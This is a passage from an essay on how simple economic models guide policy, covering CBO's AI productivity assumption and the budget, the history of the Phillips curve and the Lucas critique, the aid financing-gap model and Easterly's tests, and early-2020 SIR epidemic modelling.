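CBO's short texts describe AI's effect on growth without giving a number. Its January outlook, CBO (2026), lists AI among the forces that support growth in 2027 and 2028, and the February summary links faster productivity growth to the spread of generative AI. Dynan and colleagues, citing page 38 of the full February report, put the effect at 0.1 percentage point a year of extra TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. They add that CBO has not published a figure for later years. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, cites the same report for the projection that output will be 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

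The two figures are consistent. Nonfarm business is about three-quarters of the economy, so an extra tenth of a point of annual TFP growth there would directly raise GDP by only 0.75 percent after ten years. But higher productivity also brings in more investment. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra half point of TFP growth raises GDP by about 5 percent after a decade, which implies about 1 percent for a tenth of a point.

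The 0.1 is an estimate, not the output of a model of AI. CBO (2025) explains that its forecasters use a Solow-type growth model, in which potential output depends on the labour force, capital and TFP. They enter TFP growth as an estimate. CBO's reason for a small estimate, quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, is that companies usually take years to fit such technologies into their work. The same passage refers to AI applications "currently in production". CBO finished its forecast in early December 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had published was under three hours.

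The evidence on productivity does not yet contradict CBO. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. Syverson (2026) thinks nobody can yet be certain whether AI affects productivity across the economy, although case studies show gains in particular businesses.

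An effect of 0.1 points would be almost impossible to detect. If productivity growth varies by about one point from year to year around its average, a 0.1-point change in that average would take some 400 years of data to stand out at two standard errors. A change of 0.7 points would take about eight years, and a change of 2.6 would show almost at once. CBO therefore cannot confirm its figure of 0.1 from the data, but it could discover fairly soon if that figure was far too low.

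Even a large change in productivity growth would leave its cause in dispute. US labour productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. An analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the rise to employers returning to normal staffing after holding on to workers through the pandemic. According to Huxiu's summary, *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), the analysis found that none of six measures of industries' exposure to AI explained the rise. It also warns that the federal government could have to borrow $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the staffing effect wears off.

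That warning concerns a much larger change in productivity growth than CBO's AI assumption. By the same analysis, a tenth of a point of productivity growth is worth about $300 billion over ten years, so $2.2 trillion corresponds to roughly 0.7 points. The budget effect of the AI assumption is about 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects for 2027–2036. The assumption lowers projected federal debt in 2036 by around two points of GDP, and that debt still reaches 120 percent of GDP. CBO's number is poorly supported, but it is small enough that an error as large as the number itself would do little harm.

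### What faster growth would do to the debt

The Yale model projects federal debt at 118 percent of GDP in 2035 without a productivity surge, and at 100.3 percent with 2.5 percent productivity growth and full employment. If growth is the same but AI pushes many people out of the labour force, debt reaches 108 percent if the government pays them about as much as unemployment benefits do now, and 112 percent if payments are closer to an average retirement benefit. Two-thirds of the reduction in debt can therefore disappear even if the growth forecast is correct.

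Yale's follow-up in July added the tax system to its analysis. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that an AI boom would have a limited benefit for the budget under current tax policies, because it shifts income from labour to capital, which the government taxes less.

In a Brookings Institution paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) reach a similar result. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. More than half of that reduction could be lost if people live longer and draw more benefits, displaced workers need support, income shifts to capital, interest rates rise, and an AI arms race raises defence spending. Of all the variables, the growth rate has by far the largest effect on the deficit.

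These results lose detail when others report them. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, converted the Brookings saving to dollars. The $2.2 trillion is a little under 5 percent of CBO's projected GDP for 2036, so it is probably a cut in a single year's deficit, but the headline presents it as a cut in the debt.

Dynan and colleagues calculate that if TFP grew half a percentage point a year faster for thirty years, and the extra income were distributed as income is today, federal debt in 2056 would be 39 points of GDP lower than the 175 percent CBO projects. Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher tax revenue relative to GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 arise because spending grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, not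 wages, and the projection raises defence and other annually approved spending only with inflation for the first ten years.

About three-quarters of the saving depends on Congress letting public services and benefits shrink relative to national income for three decades. Over the past several decades, Congress has generally kept revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes stable as a share of GDP. Dynan and colleagues call the improvement "at least partly illusory" for that reason. Even a perfect forecast of AI's effect on productivity would not solve this problem.

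### When the office must print one number

Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would use a bigger boost than 0.1 if he were writing the forecast now, but that he doesn't "think anybody can know" the right figure. He thinks the uncertainty matters more to policymakers than the growth rate.

A budget still needs a single path for revenue. CBO says it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and with AI it matters whether that means the median or the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, a 30 percent chance that it adds 0.7 and a 10 percent chance that it adds 2.6. The median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.53. An office should publish the median if it wants to be too high as often as too low, and something near the mean if it wants its average error over many budgets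 to be zero.

Raising the AI growth estimate from 0.1 to the 0.7 in Yale's scenario would remove about $1.8 trillion from projected ten-year deficits, if the effect is proportional. Lawmakers could then spend that money or cut taxes without making the projected debt look worse than it does today. If the growth failed to come, the borrowing would remain. If a budget office uses a low figure and growth turns out higher, the government still collects the extra revenue, and Congress can decide later what to do with it. This asymmetry is a good argument for using the low figure in the baseline, even for someone who, like Elmendorf, expects more growth. There is also pressure toward higher projections. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the administration expects the economy to grow 3.0 percent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent.

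However, an assumption that is cautious for estimating revenue can make officials complacent about AI's other effects. An official who reads 0.1 points as a forecast of how much AI will change the economy may see no reason to prepare for large job losses. A budget office can reduce that risk by listing the AI assumption separately, alongside the budgetary cost of each tenth of a point of error. CBO already publishes much of the information needed. Its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036, a range 24 times as wide as the AI assumption. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) presents four less favourable economic scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and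 $379 billion to ten-year deficits.

Other groups can apply such rules of thumb to whichever growth estimate they find most credible. Third Way, a Washington policy group, has done this with Penn Wharton's yearly projections. The method is transparent, but it assumes that growth from AI affects taxes and spending the same way as any other growth, which the Yale and Brookings models contradict.

For decisions outside the baseline, Dynan and colleagues suggest policies that work like insurance. A government could start a small programme of retraining and wage support now and expand it if job losses mount, or pass a law that starts help automatically once unemployment stays above a set level. Such a trigger needs no estimate of AI's effect on growth and uses a statistic the government already collects every month. It would also take effect in an ordinary recession. Elmendorf would not object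 to that, since he wants to help people who lose their jobs for any reason and thinks attempts to identify the cause seldom succeed.

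## The Phillips curve: a stable relation that shifted when policy leaned on it

Dynan and colleagues would use the unemployment rate to trigger help for workers. The same rate was the input to the best-known small curve that economists have offered to governments, which A. W. Phillips of the London School of Economics published in 1958 in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*. He reasoned that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work, while workers resist wage cuts even when many are. The curve relating wage growth to unemployment should therefore be steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high unemployment.

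### Six averages and three constants

Phillips began with British figures for the 53 years from 1861 to 1913. He sorted the years into six bands, from unemployment of 2 percent or less up to 7 to 11 percent, and averaged each band. The averaging cancelled out much of the business cycle, because at any given level of unemployment wages rose faster when unemployment was falling than when it was rising. He then fitted

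y + 0.900 = 9.638 x^(−1.394)

where y is the yearly percentage change in wages and x is the unemployment rate. He estimated two of the constants by least squares from the four lowest bands. He chose the third, 0.900, by trial and error, so that the curve passed close to the other two points.

Setting y to 0 gives x = 5.48, the unemployment rate at which wages stay constant. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, wages can grow by 2 percent without pushing up prices, and setting y to 2 gives x = 2.37. Phillips reports these rates as about 5½ percent and a little under 2½ percent.

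The curve has three constants, so its close fit to six points proves little, but Phillips also checked it against later years. Unemployment averaged 10.94 percent between 1925 and 1929. At that level the curve predicts that wages will fall by 0.56 percent a year, and they actually fell by 0.60 percent. In each year from 1953 to 1956, the curve came within 0.1 percentage points of the actual wage rise, which ranged from 3.0 to 7.9 percent.

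The second check is somewhat weaker than it looks. Phillips related wages to unemployment seven months earlier only after he saw that the points without this lag formed a loop around the curve. He also explained the curve's misses separately. Wages rose by 10.5 percent in 1951, twice the rate the curve gives, and he attributed the excess to import prices. The equation cannot produce a wage fall of more than 0.9 percent a year, yet wages fell by 22 percent in 1921. Even so, a curve fitted to data from before 1914 predicted wages in the 1950s, and few of the AI models have passed a test that hard. Phillips still called his conclusions tentative.

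### An American menu

Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow of MIT looked for the same relation in American data. In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (Samuelson and Solow, 1960), they found points "all over the place". A pattern appeared once they set aside the years from 1933 to 1941 and the start of the First World War, but the relation had already shifted. Wages grew in line with productivity at about 3 percent unemployment before the Second World War, and at 5 or 6 percent after 1946.

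Samuelson and Solow drew a curve for prices from the postwar pattern but published no equation for it. On their curve, stable prices required about 5½ percent unemployment, and 3 percent unemployment came with about 4½ percent inflation a year. The caption called the curve a "menu of choice". They described the numbers as their best guesses for the next few years and warned that policy itself might shift the curve. For example, a period of weak demand might lower people's expectations of wage growth and so move the curve down. The curve could help rank policy options over a few years, but they gave reasons not to use it for longer.

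### Adding expected inflation

In *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time* (1967), Edmund Phelps argued that the Phillips curve shifts with expected inflation. If a government holds unemployment low and accepts some inflation, people learn to expect that inflation and build it into wages and prices, which moves the whole curve up by the amount they expect. In Phelps's model, inflation is steady at only one unemployment rate, and a government that holds unemployment below that rate gets ever-rising inflation.

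Milton Friedman reached a similar result in a December 1967 lecture, published as *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968). He called the sustainable rate the "natural" rate of unemployment. He thought Phillips was wrong to use money wages, because workers and employers care about what the wages will buy. Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so the trade-off is temporary. Friedman guessed that the initial effect would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades.

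The menu's two points are enough for an example. A straight line through them gives 1.8 points of inflation for each point of unemployment below 5.5. Adding expectations gives

π = kπᵉ + 1.8(5.5 − u)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, u is unemployment and k is the share of expected inflation that passes into prices. Suppose that people expect last year's inflation to continue, prices have been stable, and the government holds unemployment at 3 percent.

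| Year | k = 0 (the menu) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 (Phelps and Friedman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| Eventually | 4.5% | 9.0% | rises without limit |

The three versions agree in the first year. They also fit equally well over any period when people expect stable prices, because πᵉ is then zero and k drops out of the equation. Phelps suspected something like this. He thought published studies had probably averaged several curves because expected inflation had varied so little. Friedman thought a Phillips curve would look stable whenever average inflation was stable.

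With k = 1, the government also has to undo its earlier reduction in unemployment. Three years at 3 percent unemployment amount to 7.5 point-years below 5.5 percent. Bringing inflation down from 13.5 percent to zero then takes 7.5 point-years above 5.5 percent, such as a single year at 13 percent. On a curve that flattens at high unemployment, as Phillips's does, the later increase would be larger than the earlier reduction.

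The 1950s data fit this account only if expectations adjust slowly. British retail prices rose by roughly 2 to 5 percent a year from 1953 to 1956, yet wages still followed a curve with no term for expected inflation. That is compatible with Friedman's guess that adjustment takes decades, but not with the one-year adjustment in the table.

### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas generalised the objection in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. The equations in a model of the economy summarise the decisions of people and firms, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. When the government changes how it sets policy, those decisions change, and so do the model's fitted constants, even if the model had forecast well until then.

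His version of the Phillips curve shows which constants move. A seller who sees the price of her product rise can't tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. She should produce more only in the first case. Lucas's equation for total output is

output = trend + θβ(P − expected P)

P is the general price level, and β measures how willing sellers are to produce more now and less later. The weight θ equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, θ is 0.8. If erratic policy raises σ² to 16, θ falls to 0.2, and the same price surprise has a quarter of its former effect on output, even though β has not changed.

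A statistician who fits this economy's data finds a stable trade-off between inflation and output as long as average inflation stays constant. A government that acts on it by permanently raising average inflation gets no extra output.

Lucas also explained why practitioners might not notice the curve drifting. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and adjusted the constants when errors accumulated, so their short-term forecasts stayed good. He wrote that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the early-1970s inflation, but not the shift in the curve that followed.

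### The 1970s and the verdicts on the models

According to Lucas and Thomas Sargent, models of the late 1960s predicted that the United States could sustain 4 percent unemployment with 4 percent inflation. Official figures put unemployment at 3.5 percent and inflation at 5.5 percent in 1969, and at 8.5 and 9.1 percent in 1975. The 1960 menu of unemployment and inflation rates implied that prices would fall at 8.5 percent unemployment. *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, which Lucas and Sargent presented at a 1978 conference, called the result "econometric failure on a grand scale" and concluded that the existing models were of no value in guiding policy.

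Many economists disagreed. Benjamin Friedman of Harvard, who discussed the paper at the conference, pointed out that Lucas's own theory depends on an arbitrary assumption about the order in which people learn prices. A cobbler who sees shoe prices rise before he learns that leather prices have risen will make more shoes. If he learns about leather first, he will make fewer, and the predicted effect of inflation on output changes sign. Sergi, a historian of the debate, finds that Keynesian modellers answered Lucas mainly with evidence. They argued that their parameters had stayed stable, and that adding supply shocks to their models explained the decade more simply.

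Phillips had made an exception for years when import prices rose very fast, so an oil shock was a known way for the curve to fail. But oil prices and expected inflation both rose in the 1970s, so the decade's aggregate data can't cleanly separate the two explanations. Economists revised the curve rather than discarding it. Hall and Sargent (2017) report in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* that the immediate response to Friedman was to add a term for expectations that adapt to past inflation.

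A cleaner test came in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker abruptly changed its policy to bring inflation down. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that the change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it directly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. A fitted relation may therefore not shift soon after policy changes, and how far and how soon it shifts has to be estimated from data.

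### Did policymakers rely on the curve?

In the usual account, governments accepted higher inflation to get lower unemployment, then learned from Friedman that the tradeoff would not last. Humphrey (1986) wrote that economists widely interpreted the Phillips curve as a stable and lasting set of combinations of inflation and unemployment. The Oxford economist James Forder argues in *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* that the usual account is wrong at nearly every step. The idea that wages grow more slowly when unemployment is high was common in the 1950s. *The Phillips curve myth*, his short summary, adds that economists understood the point about expectations long before 1968 and that practically none of them saw the curve as an argument for inflation.

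Forder's strongest evidence, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, is that writers in the 1960s did not read the 1960 paper as advocating inflation. Lucas and Sargent, replying to Benjamin Friedman, said that the builders of the leading models had recommended deliberate expansion on the basis of their 1970 predictions. They called this episode well documented but cited no document. When a blogger asked for one in *What did Lucas and Sargent mean* (2015), Forder answered that the nearest candidate was a 1970 paper by Robert Gordon, which did not assume that expectations could stay wrong forever. Another reader quoted the Keynesian economist James Tobin, who in 1971 thought that estimates of the trade-off might well get worse.

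Reviewing Forder's book, Mazumder (2015) accepts that Samuelson and Solow were not promoting inflation but finds Forder's case about policy overstated. The curve appeared often in the *Economic Report of the President*, and central bankers who privately welcomed some inflation were unlikely to say so in public. In *The Samuelson-Solow Phillips curve and the great inflation*, Hall and Hart (2012) argue that Samuelson and Solow's 1960 paper helped create an environment that allowed inflation, even though it mentioned that the curve could shift.

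Forder is probably right that the textbook story makes economists of the 1960s look more naive than they were. Samuelson and Solow's text contains the warning they supposedly missed. Even Lucas and Sargent conceded that the erratic American policy of the 1970s did not come from the models' recommendations. But the curve did appear in official reports, which is a kind of influence, and officials' silence is weak evidence about what they believed. The record supports the claim that the curve made some inflation look acceptable, but not the claim that it caused the inflation.

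The point about parameters holds whoever is right, because expectations respond to inflation whether it comes from deliberate policy, war spending or an oil shock. The prediction of 4 percent unemployment with 4 percent inflation failed even if no minister ever acted on it. If Forder is right, we can no longer conclude that officials were foolish to trust the curve, or that more careful officials would have been safe.

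### Parameters that survive a change of policy

A parameter is likely to survive a policy change if it describes something people would not revise when they learn of it. In Lucas's equation, β is a reasonable candidate because it depends on how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more now and less later, but the weight θ is not, because it depends on how much policy makes prices fluctuate.

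No parameter stays fixed under every policy. Friedman's natural rate of unemployment should not change when the money supply grows faster or slower, but he said that minimum wages, union strength and better information about job vacancies would all change it. How long people expect a policy to last can matter as much as the policy itself. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit that alternates between about five years off and about one year on could stimulate investment around 4.5 times as much as estimates that treat it as permanent would predict, because firms hurry to use it. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller.

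The same test applies to the skill-loss model. Its forgetting rate, if anyone measured it well, might stay the same under a rule that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI, because it describes memory. Its parameters for how readily people delegate and how strongly they copy one another describe choices people make without such a rule. Park and colleagues kept both of these parameters fixed when they simulated the rule's effect, although people who knew they had to work unaided one day in five might well delegate more on the other four.

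## The financing gap: a one-parameter growth model in development aid

From the 1950s on, economists who planned foreign aid also treated as fixed a number that depends on what people and governments do. It is the *incremental capital-output ratio*, or ICOR, the dollars of new machines, roads and buildings a country needs to produce one more dollar of output a year. The ICOR is the only parameter in their growth equation:

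g = (I/Y) / µ

Here g is the growth rate of output, I is investment, Y is output and µ is the ICOR. If each extra dollar of output takes µ dollars of new capital, investing I raises output by I/µ, and dividing by Y gives the growth rate. A country with an ICOR of 4 that invests 20 percent of its output grows by 5 percent a year.

Planners ran the equation backwards. They chose a growth target, worked out the investment it required, and subtracted what the country could save:

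A/Y = µg − S/Y

A is aid and S is domestic saving. If the growth target is 5 percent and the ratio µ is 4, the country must invest 20 percent of output. If it saves 12 percent, aid must supply the other 8 percent, which is the *financing gap*. Because the gap is the difference between two larger numbers, it is very sensitive to µ. Economists usually put µ between 2 and 5. At 2 the country needs no aid, at 3 the gap is 3 percent of output, and at 5 it is 13 percent.

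### From recessions to an aid target

Economists call this the Harrod-Domar model, after Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, but neither designed it for this purpose. Domar's 1946 article was about recessions and investment in the United States. According to *Beyond capital fundamentalism* (Boianovsky 2015), both men were asking how demand could keep pace with an economy's growing capacity, and in Domar's model higher saving could cause unemployment. Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, was apparently the first to apply the formula to development planning, in 1952. Domar thought the ratio was more likely a result of saving and technical progress than a cause of growth.

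The ratio was attractive because it looked stable, at around 3 in long runs of data. The Marshall Plan had also just helped rebuild Europe, and Krueger writes in *Aid in the Development Process* that many people expected similar transfers to transform poor countries.

The model then helped support a target that is still in use, that rich countries give 0.7 percent of their income as official aid. *Ghost of 0.7%* (Clemens and Moss 2005) traces its history. In 1958 the World Council of Churches proposed that rich countries give 1 percent of their income, and it left no record of how it chose the figure. Over the next few years two economists, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Hollis Chenery, used versions of the gap calculation to estimate how much foreign capital developing countries needed. Their estimates for the 1960s ranged from about $6 billion to $17 billion a year. Rich countries' income was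 about $1 trillion, so 1 percent of it, about $10 billion, fell within that range and seemed to have scientific backing. In 1969 a commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, replaced this goal for all capital flows with one of 0.7 percent for official aid. A former staff member remembered a debate over whether it should be 0.70 or 0.75.

Clemens and Moss repeated the calculation with a ratio of 3.5 and a growth target of 6 percent, which together require investment of 21 percent of output. In 1963 the poorest countries saved 13.1 percent of their output, and the gap was 0.64 percent of rich countries' output. By 2003 they saved 20.3 percent and the rich countries were much richer, so the gap was 0.03 percent, of which official aid would supply about a third. For all developing countries together, the gap was negative. A ratio of 4 would make the poorest countries'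 2003 gap about five times as large, but still far below 0.7 percent.

Clemens and Moss argue that the method cannot justify any aid target, and they don't claim that these amounts are the right ones. Muniz and Ferreira (2022), in *Is the 0.7% goal of ODA/GNI still adequate for the recipients?*, used data for 2014 to 2019 and also found that needs were below the target under almost all assumptions. The 0.7 percent figure has stayed the same. In 2005, Britain, France and four other countries promised for the first time to reach it.

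### A routine at the World Bank

World Bank staff were applying Harrod-Domar-type models to the savings gap by 1967, when one of them wrote *The mechanics of growth and debt*. In 1971, when Chenery was chief economic adviser to the Bank's president, its economists put his version on a computer. Agarwala (1972), in *A Survey of the World Bank's Macro Models*, describes models built to a uniform pattern for 30 countries so that the Bank could estimate the world's demand for foreign capital. He reported that the simple, flexible models had proved the most useful, and he argued that a model should be judged by whether its user makes better decisions. That is a sensible standard, but applying it would have required the Bank to check how the decisions turned out.

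By then several economists had published evidence against the model. Harvey Leibenstein found in 1966, from 18 countries, that the incremental capital-output ratio was low when growth was high. He concluded that growth determined the ratio, so planners should not treat the ratio as the cause. Two years later Paul Streeten concluded that nobody could use the ratio to calculate how much investment a given rise in output required. During the 1980s most academic development economists turned from the quantity of investment to prices and the efficient use of resources.

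The model outlasted this change by decades. In the 1990s more than 90 percent of the World Bank's country economists used some variant of it, according to *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (Easterly, 1999). They assumed an ICOR and a saving rate, calculated the gap for a growth target, and presented the result at meetings where donors agreed on aid. For Uganda in 1996 they used a 7 percent target and an ICOR of 3. The International Monetary Fund trained officials from developing countries to multiply target growth by the ICOR. Easterly, who worked at the Bank, had helped to extend its version of the model.

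Donors also used their own judgement and did not always allocate money by the calculation. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development used the equation in a 1995 report, but its chief economist told Easterly that the bank did not lend on that basis. Even so, the World Bank used the model in 2002 to estimate that halving world poverty would take an extra $40 billion to $60 billion of aid, roughly doubling the total. Easterly's *Can Foreign Aid Buy Growth?* reports that in January 2003 the World Bank's website still described its official projection model as based on the gap approach.

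### Easterly's test

Easterly estimated that donors had given $1 trillion in aid between 1960 and 1994, mostly on the advice of people who used this model. He found no full test of it on data from many countries, so he ran one in his 1999 paper. The model holds only if each dollar of aid adds at least a dollar to investment and investment raises growth in a fixed proportion in the short run.

To test the first link, he regressed investment on aid, both as shares of output, in each of 88 countries that had received aid between 1965 and 1995. A country passed if the coefficient was positive, statistically significant and at least 1. To test the second link, he regressed growth on the previous year's investment share in each of 138 countries with at least ten observations between 1950 and 1992. A country passed if the coefficient was positive and significant, the ICOR was between 2 and 5, and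 the constant term did not differ significantly from zero, since the model has no constant.

| Result | Aid to investment (88 countries) | Investment to growth (138 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive coefficient | 35 | 77 |
| Positive and significant | 17 | 11 |
| Negative coefficient | 53 | 61 |
| Negative and significant | 36 | 10 |
| Passed the full test | 6 | 4 |

Hong Kong, China, Tunisia, Morocco, Malta and Sri Lanka passed the first test, though Hong Kong and China had received almost no aid. Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia passed the second. Only Tunisia passed both, and Easterly thought this one success was probably due to chance.

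The first result does not show that aid reduces investment, as Easterly acknowledges. A drought can cut investment and bring in aid in the same year, which would produce a negative coefficient even if the aid helped. He was testing whether aid and investment moved together, as the model's users expected, and they did not.

Most countries could fail the second test even if the model were exactly right. Suppose the true ratio is 3.5 everywhere, growth varies by 5 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to investment, and a country's investment share varies by 4 points. With 36 yearly observations, the median in Easterly's data, the expected coefficient is 0.29 with a standard error of 0.21, and fewer than 20 of the 138 countries would pass. The 61 negative coefficients are therefore stronger evidence against the model than the fact that only 4 countries passed, since on these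 figures only about 12 coefficients would be negative by chance.

Easterly also combined the two links, with a ratio of 3.5, to predict each country's income. If Zambia had turned all its aid into investment and all that investment into growth, its income per person would have been about $20,000 by the early 1990s. Its actual income per person was under $500, lower than in 1960, and its investment rate had fallen as its aid rose.

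Zambia is one of the worst cases because it began with high investment and received a great deal of aid. Comparing its predicted and actual growth also somewhat overstates the model's error. Easterly's formula uses aid as a share of output, which seems to mean Zambia's actual, stagnating output. If Zambia had grown as predicted, the same dollars would have been a much smaller share. But the model did badly in general, with a slightly negative correlation between predicted and actual growth across all the recipients. It predicted rapid growth for Chad, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, and failed to predict it for Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

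Defenders of the model replied that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient. Easterly looked at years in which a country grew by 7 percent or more. With a ratio of 3.5, only 9 percent of those years followed a year with the "necessary" investment. With a ratio of 2, the most favourable value, 37 percent did. He accepts that investment and growth are related over long periods, and his results don't show whether aid works in the long run.

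### A ratio that could always be made to fit

Users of the model could explain away its failures. If a country invested 20 percent of its output and grew by only 2 percent, they could calculate its ratio as 10 and conclude that its investment was of poor quality. Since the ratio is investment divided by growth, the equation fits any past result. It can predict growth only if the ratio stays constant.

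Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, which replaced Harrod-Domar in universities, gives a reason why the incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) would not stay constant if investment rose. In the model, extra capital brings diminishing returns, so long-run growth equals population growth plus technical progress, whatever the investment rate. If these add up to 4 percent a year, a country that invests 16 percent of its output has an ICOR of 4, and a planner would expect growth of 6 percent if investment rose to 24 percent. In Solow's model, growth would rise for a while and then return to 4 percent, and the ICOR would rise to 6. The ratio can look stable for decades and still change when policy relies on it, as the Phillips curve did.

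The formula also gives the recipient an incentive to save less. In the earlier example, if the country cuts its saving from 12 to 10 percent, its aid rises from 8 to 10 percent.

### Why the model lasted

The calculation requires only a few national accounts figures, a growth target and an assumed ratio. It gives donors the figure they need for their meetings, a sum of money for each country and year, and presents that sum as necessary for growth. Easterly knew of no other model that provided such a justification so easily. A budget office that must publish one figure for AI's effect on growth is under similar pressure to use a simple model.

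He suggests other reasons too. An economist criticized for using an outdated model could reply that everyone else used it. One who built a better model would do all the work, while all her colleagues shared the benefit. Academics gained little from testing a model that their own field had abandoned.

The agencies' measures of success probably mattered as well. Growth in a single year depends on so much besides aid that it can't show whether a loan worked, but the money lent is easy to count. In 2001 the Bank published a list of ten things people didn't know about it, and all ten concerned amounts of assistance. A formula that turned a growth target into a sum to lend suited an organisation that judged itself by how much it lent.

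### What a better-tested rule would have needed

Donors have to divide their money somehow, and without a formula the division may depend more on politics. Ranaweera argues in *Foreign Aid, Conditionality and Ghost of the Financing Gap* that the debate over the quality of aid had neglected an equally important question, how much aid a country requires. These are good reasons to have a rule, but they don't make the gap a reliable estimate. A simple rule based on income per person and population would also have divided the money, without relying on an estimate of aid's effect on growth.

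A rule that claimed to know the effect of aid needed at least two tests. For the first, the Bank could have fixed each country's ratio from past data, forecast growth for the next few years, and compared the errors with those of a naive forecast, such as the country's average growth so far. Its modellers knew about such comparisons, since Agarwala's survey mentions that large economic models often did no better than naive ones. The second test, measuring the effect of aid on investment, was harder because it required changes in aid unrelated to the recipient's economy. Easterly also wanted outside academics to review the models that agencies use.

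The idea that followed the financing gap had more evidence to support it. In 2000 Craig Burnside and David Dollar, economists at the World Bank, published a study of growth between 1970 and 1993. They found that aid raised growth in countries with good fiscal, monetary and trade policies. The finding spread through official reports and newspapers. In March 2002 President George W. Bush announced a $5 billion increase in American aid for countries with sound policies. Three of the 16 indicators used to choose the countries were versions of the study's policy measures.

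Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman then extended the data to 1997, filled gaps in the earlier years, and ran the same regression. The effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared in the original data when Easterly either used the standard definition of aid or averaged growth over 12 years instead of four. He thought the original study was careful and its conclusions properly hedged. The last two checks needed only the original data, so someone could have run them before the money was announced.

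## Epidemic curves in 2020: urgent decisions from the early part of a curve

Aid economists had decades to test their formula, but governments in March 2020 had days to decide whether to close schools and businesses. Most of their COVID-19 data covered only a few weeks. Some of the small models their advisers used were equations for how an infection spreads, and others were curves fitted directly to the number of deaths.

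### One growth rate, two epidemics

The simplest spread model, called SIR, divides people into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). With S, I and R as shares of the population:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The ratio β/γ is the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, the average number of people each case infects at the start of the epidemic.

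While almost everyone is susceptible, S is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. In practice, we can therefore estimate only β − γ from early case counts, not β or γ separately. But the share of people eventually infected, z, depends on the ratio R₀ = β/γ. If nobody changes their behaviour, z satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R₀z).

| | β = 0.5, γ = 0.3 | β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
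| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Average length of infection | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| R₀ | 1.67 | 3 |
| Share infected at the peak | 9% | 30% |
| Share eventually infected | 68% | 94% |
| Early growth rate if contacts halve | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Both epidemics grow by about 20 percent a day at first, but the second makes three times as many people sick at once. The last row matters most to a government choosing a policy. Halving contacts halves β, which makes the first epidemic shrink, while the second keeps growing, doubling every two weeks. A health ministry could not work out which of these would happen from early case counts, even perfect ones. Doctors can help by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which gives γ, but in early 2020 such studies had only just begun.

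### Why nobody could date the peak

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether forecasters could tell when a growing epidemic would peak. Their abstract begins, "No, they can't." They added lockdown to the SIR equations by letting susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, whether for essential work or because they ignored the rules. Over time this lowers the reproduction number from R₀ to R₀p/(p + q). If the result is below 1, the epidemic dies out, but if it is above 1, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially at a lower rate until the virus runs short of people to infect.

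The case curve can bend even when a lockdown is not working well enough. Similarly, a bend in the AI capability curve would not necessarily mean that capability is reaching a plateau.

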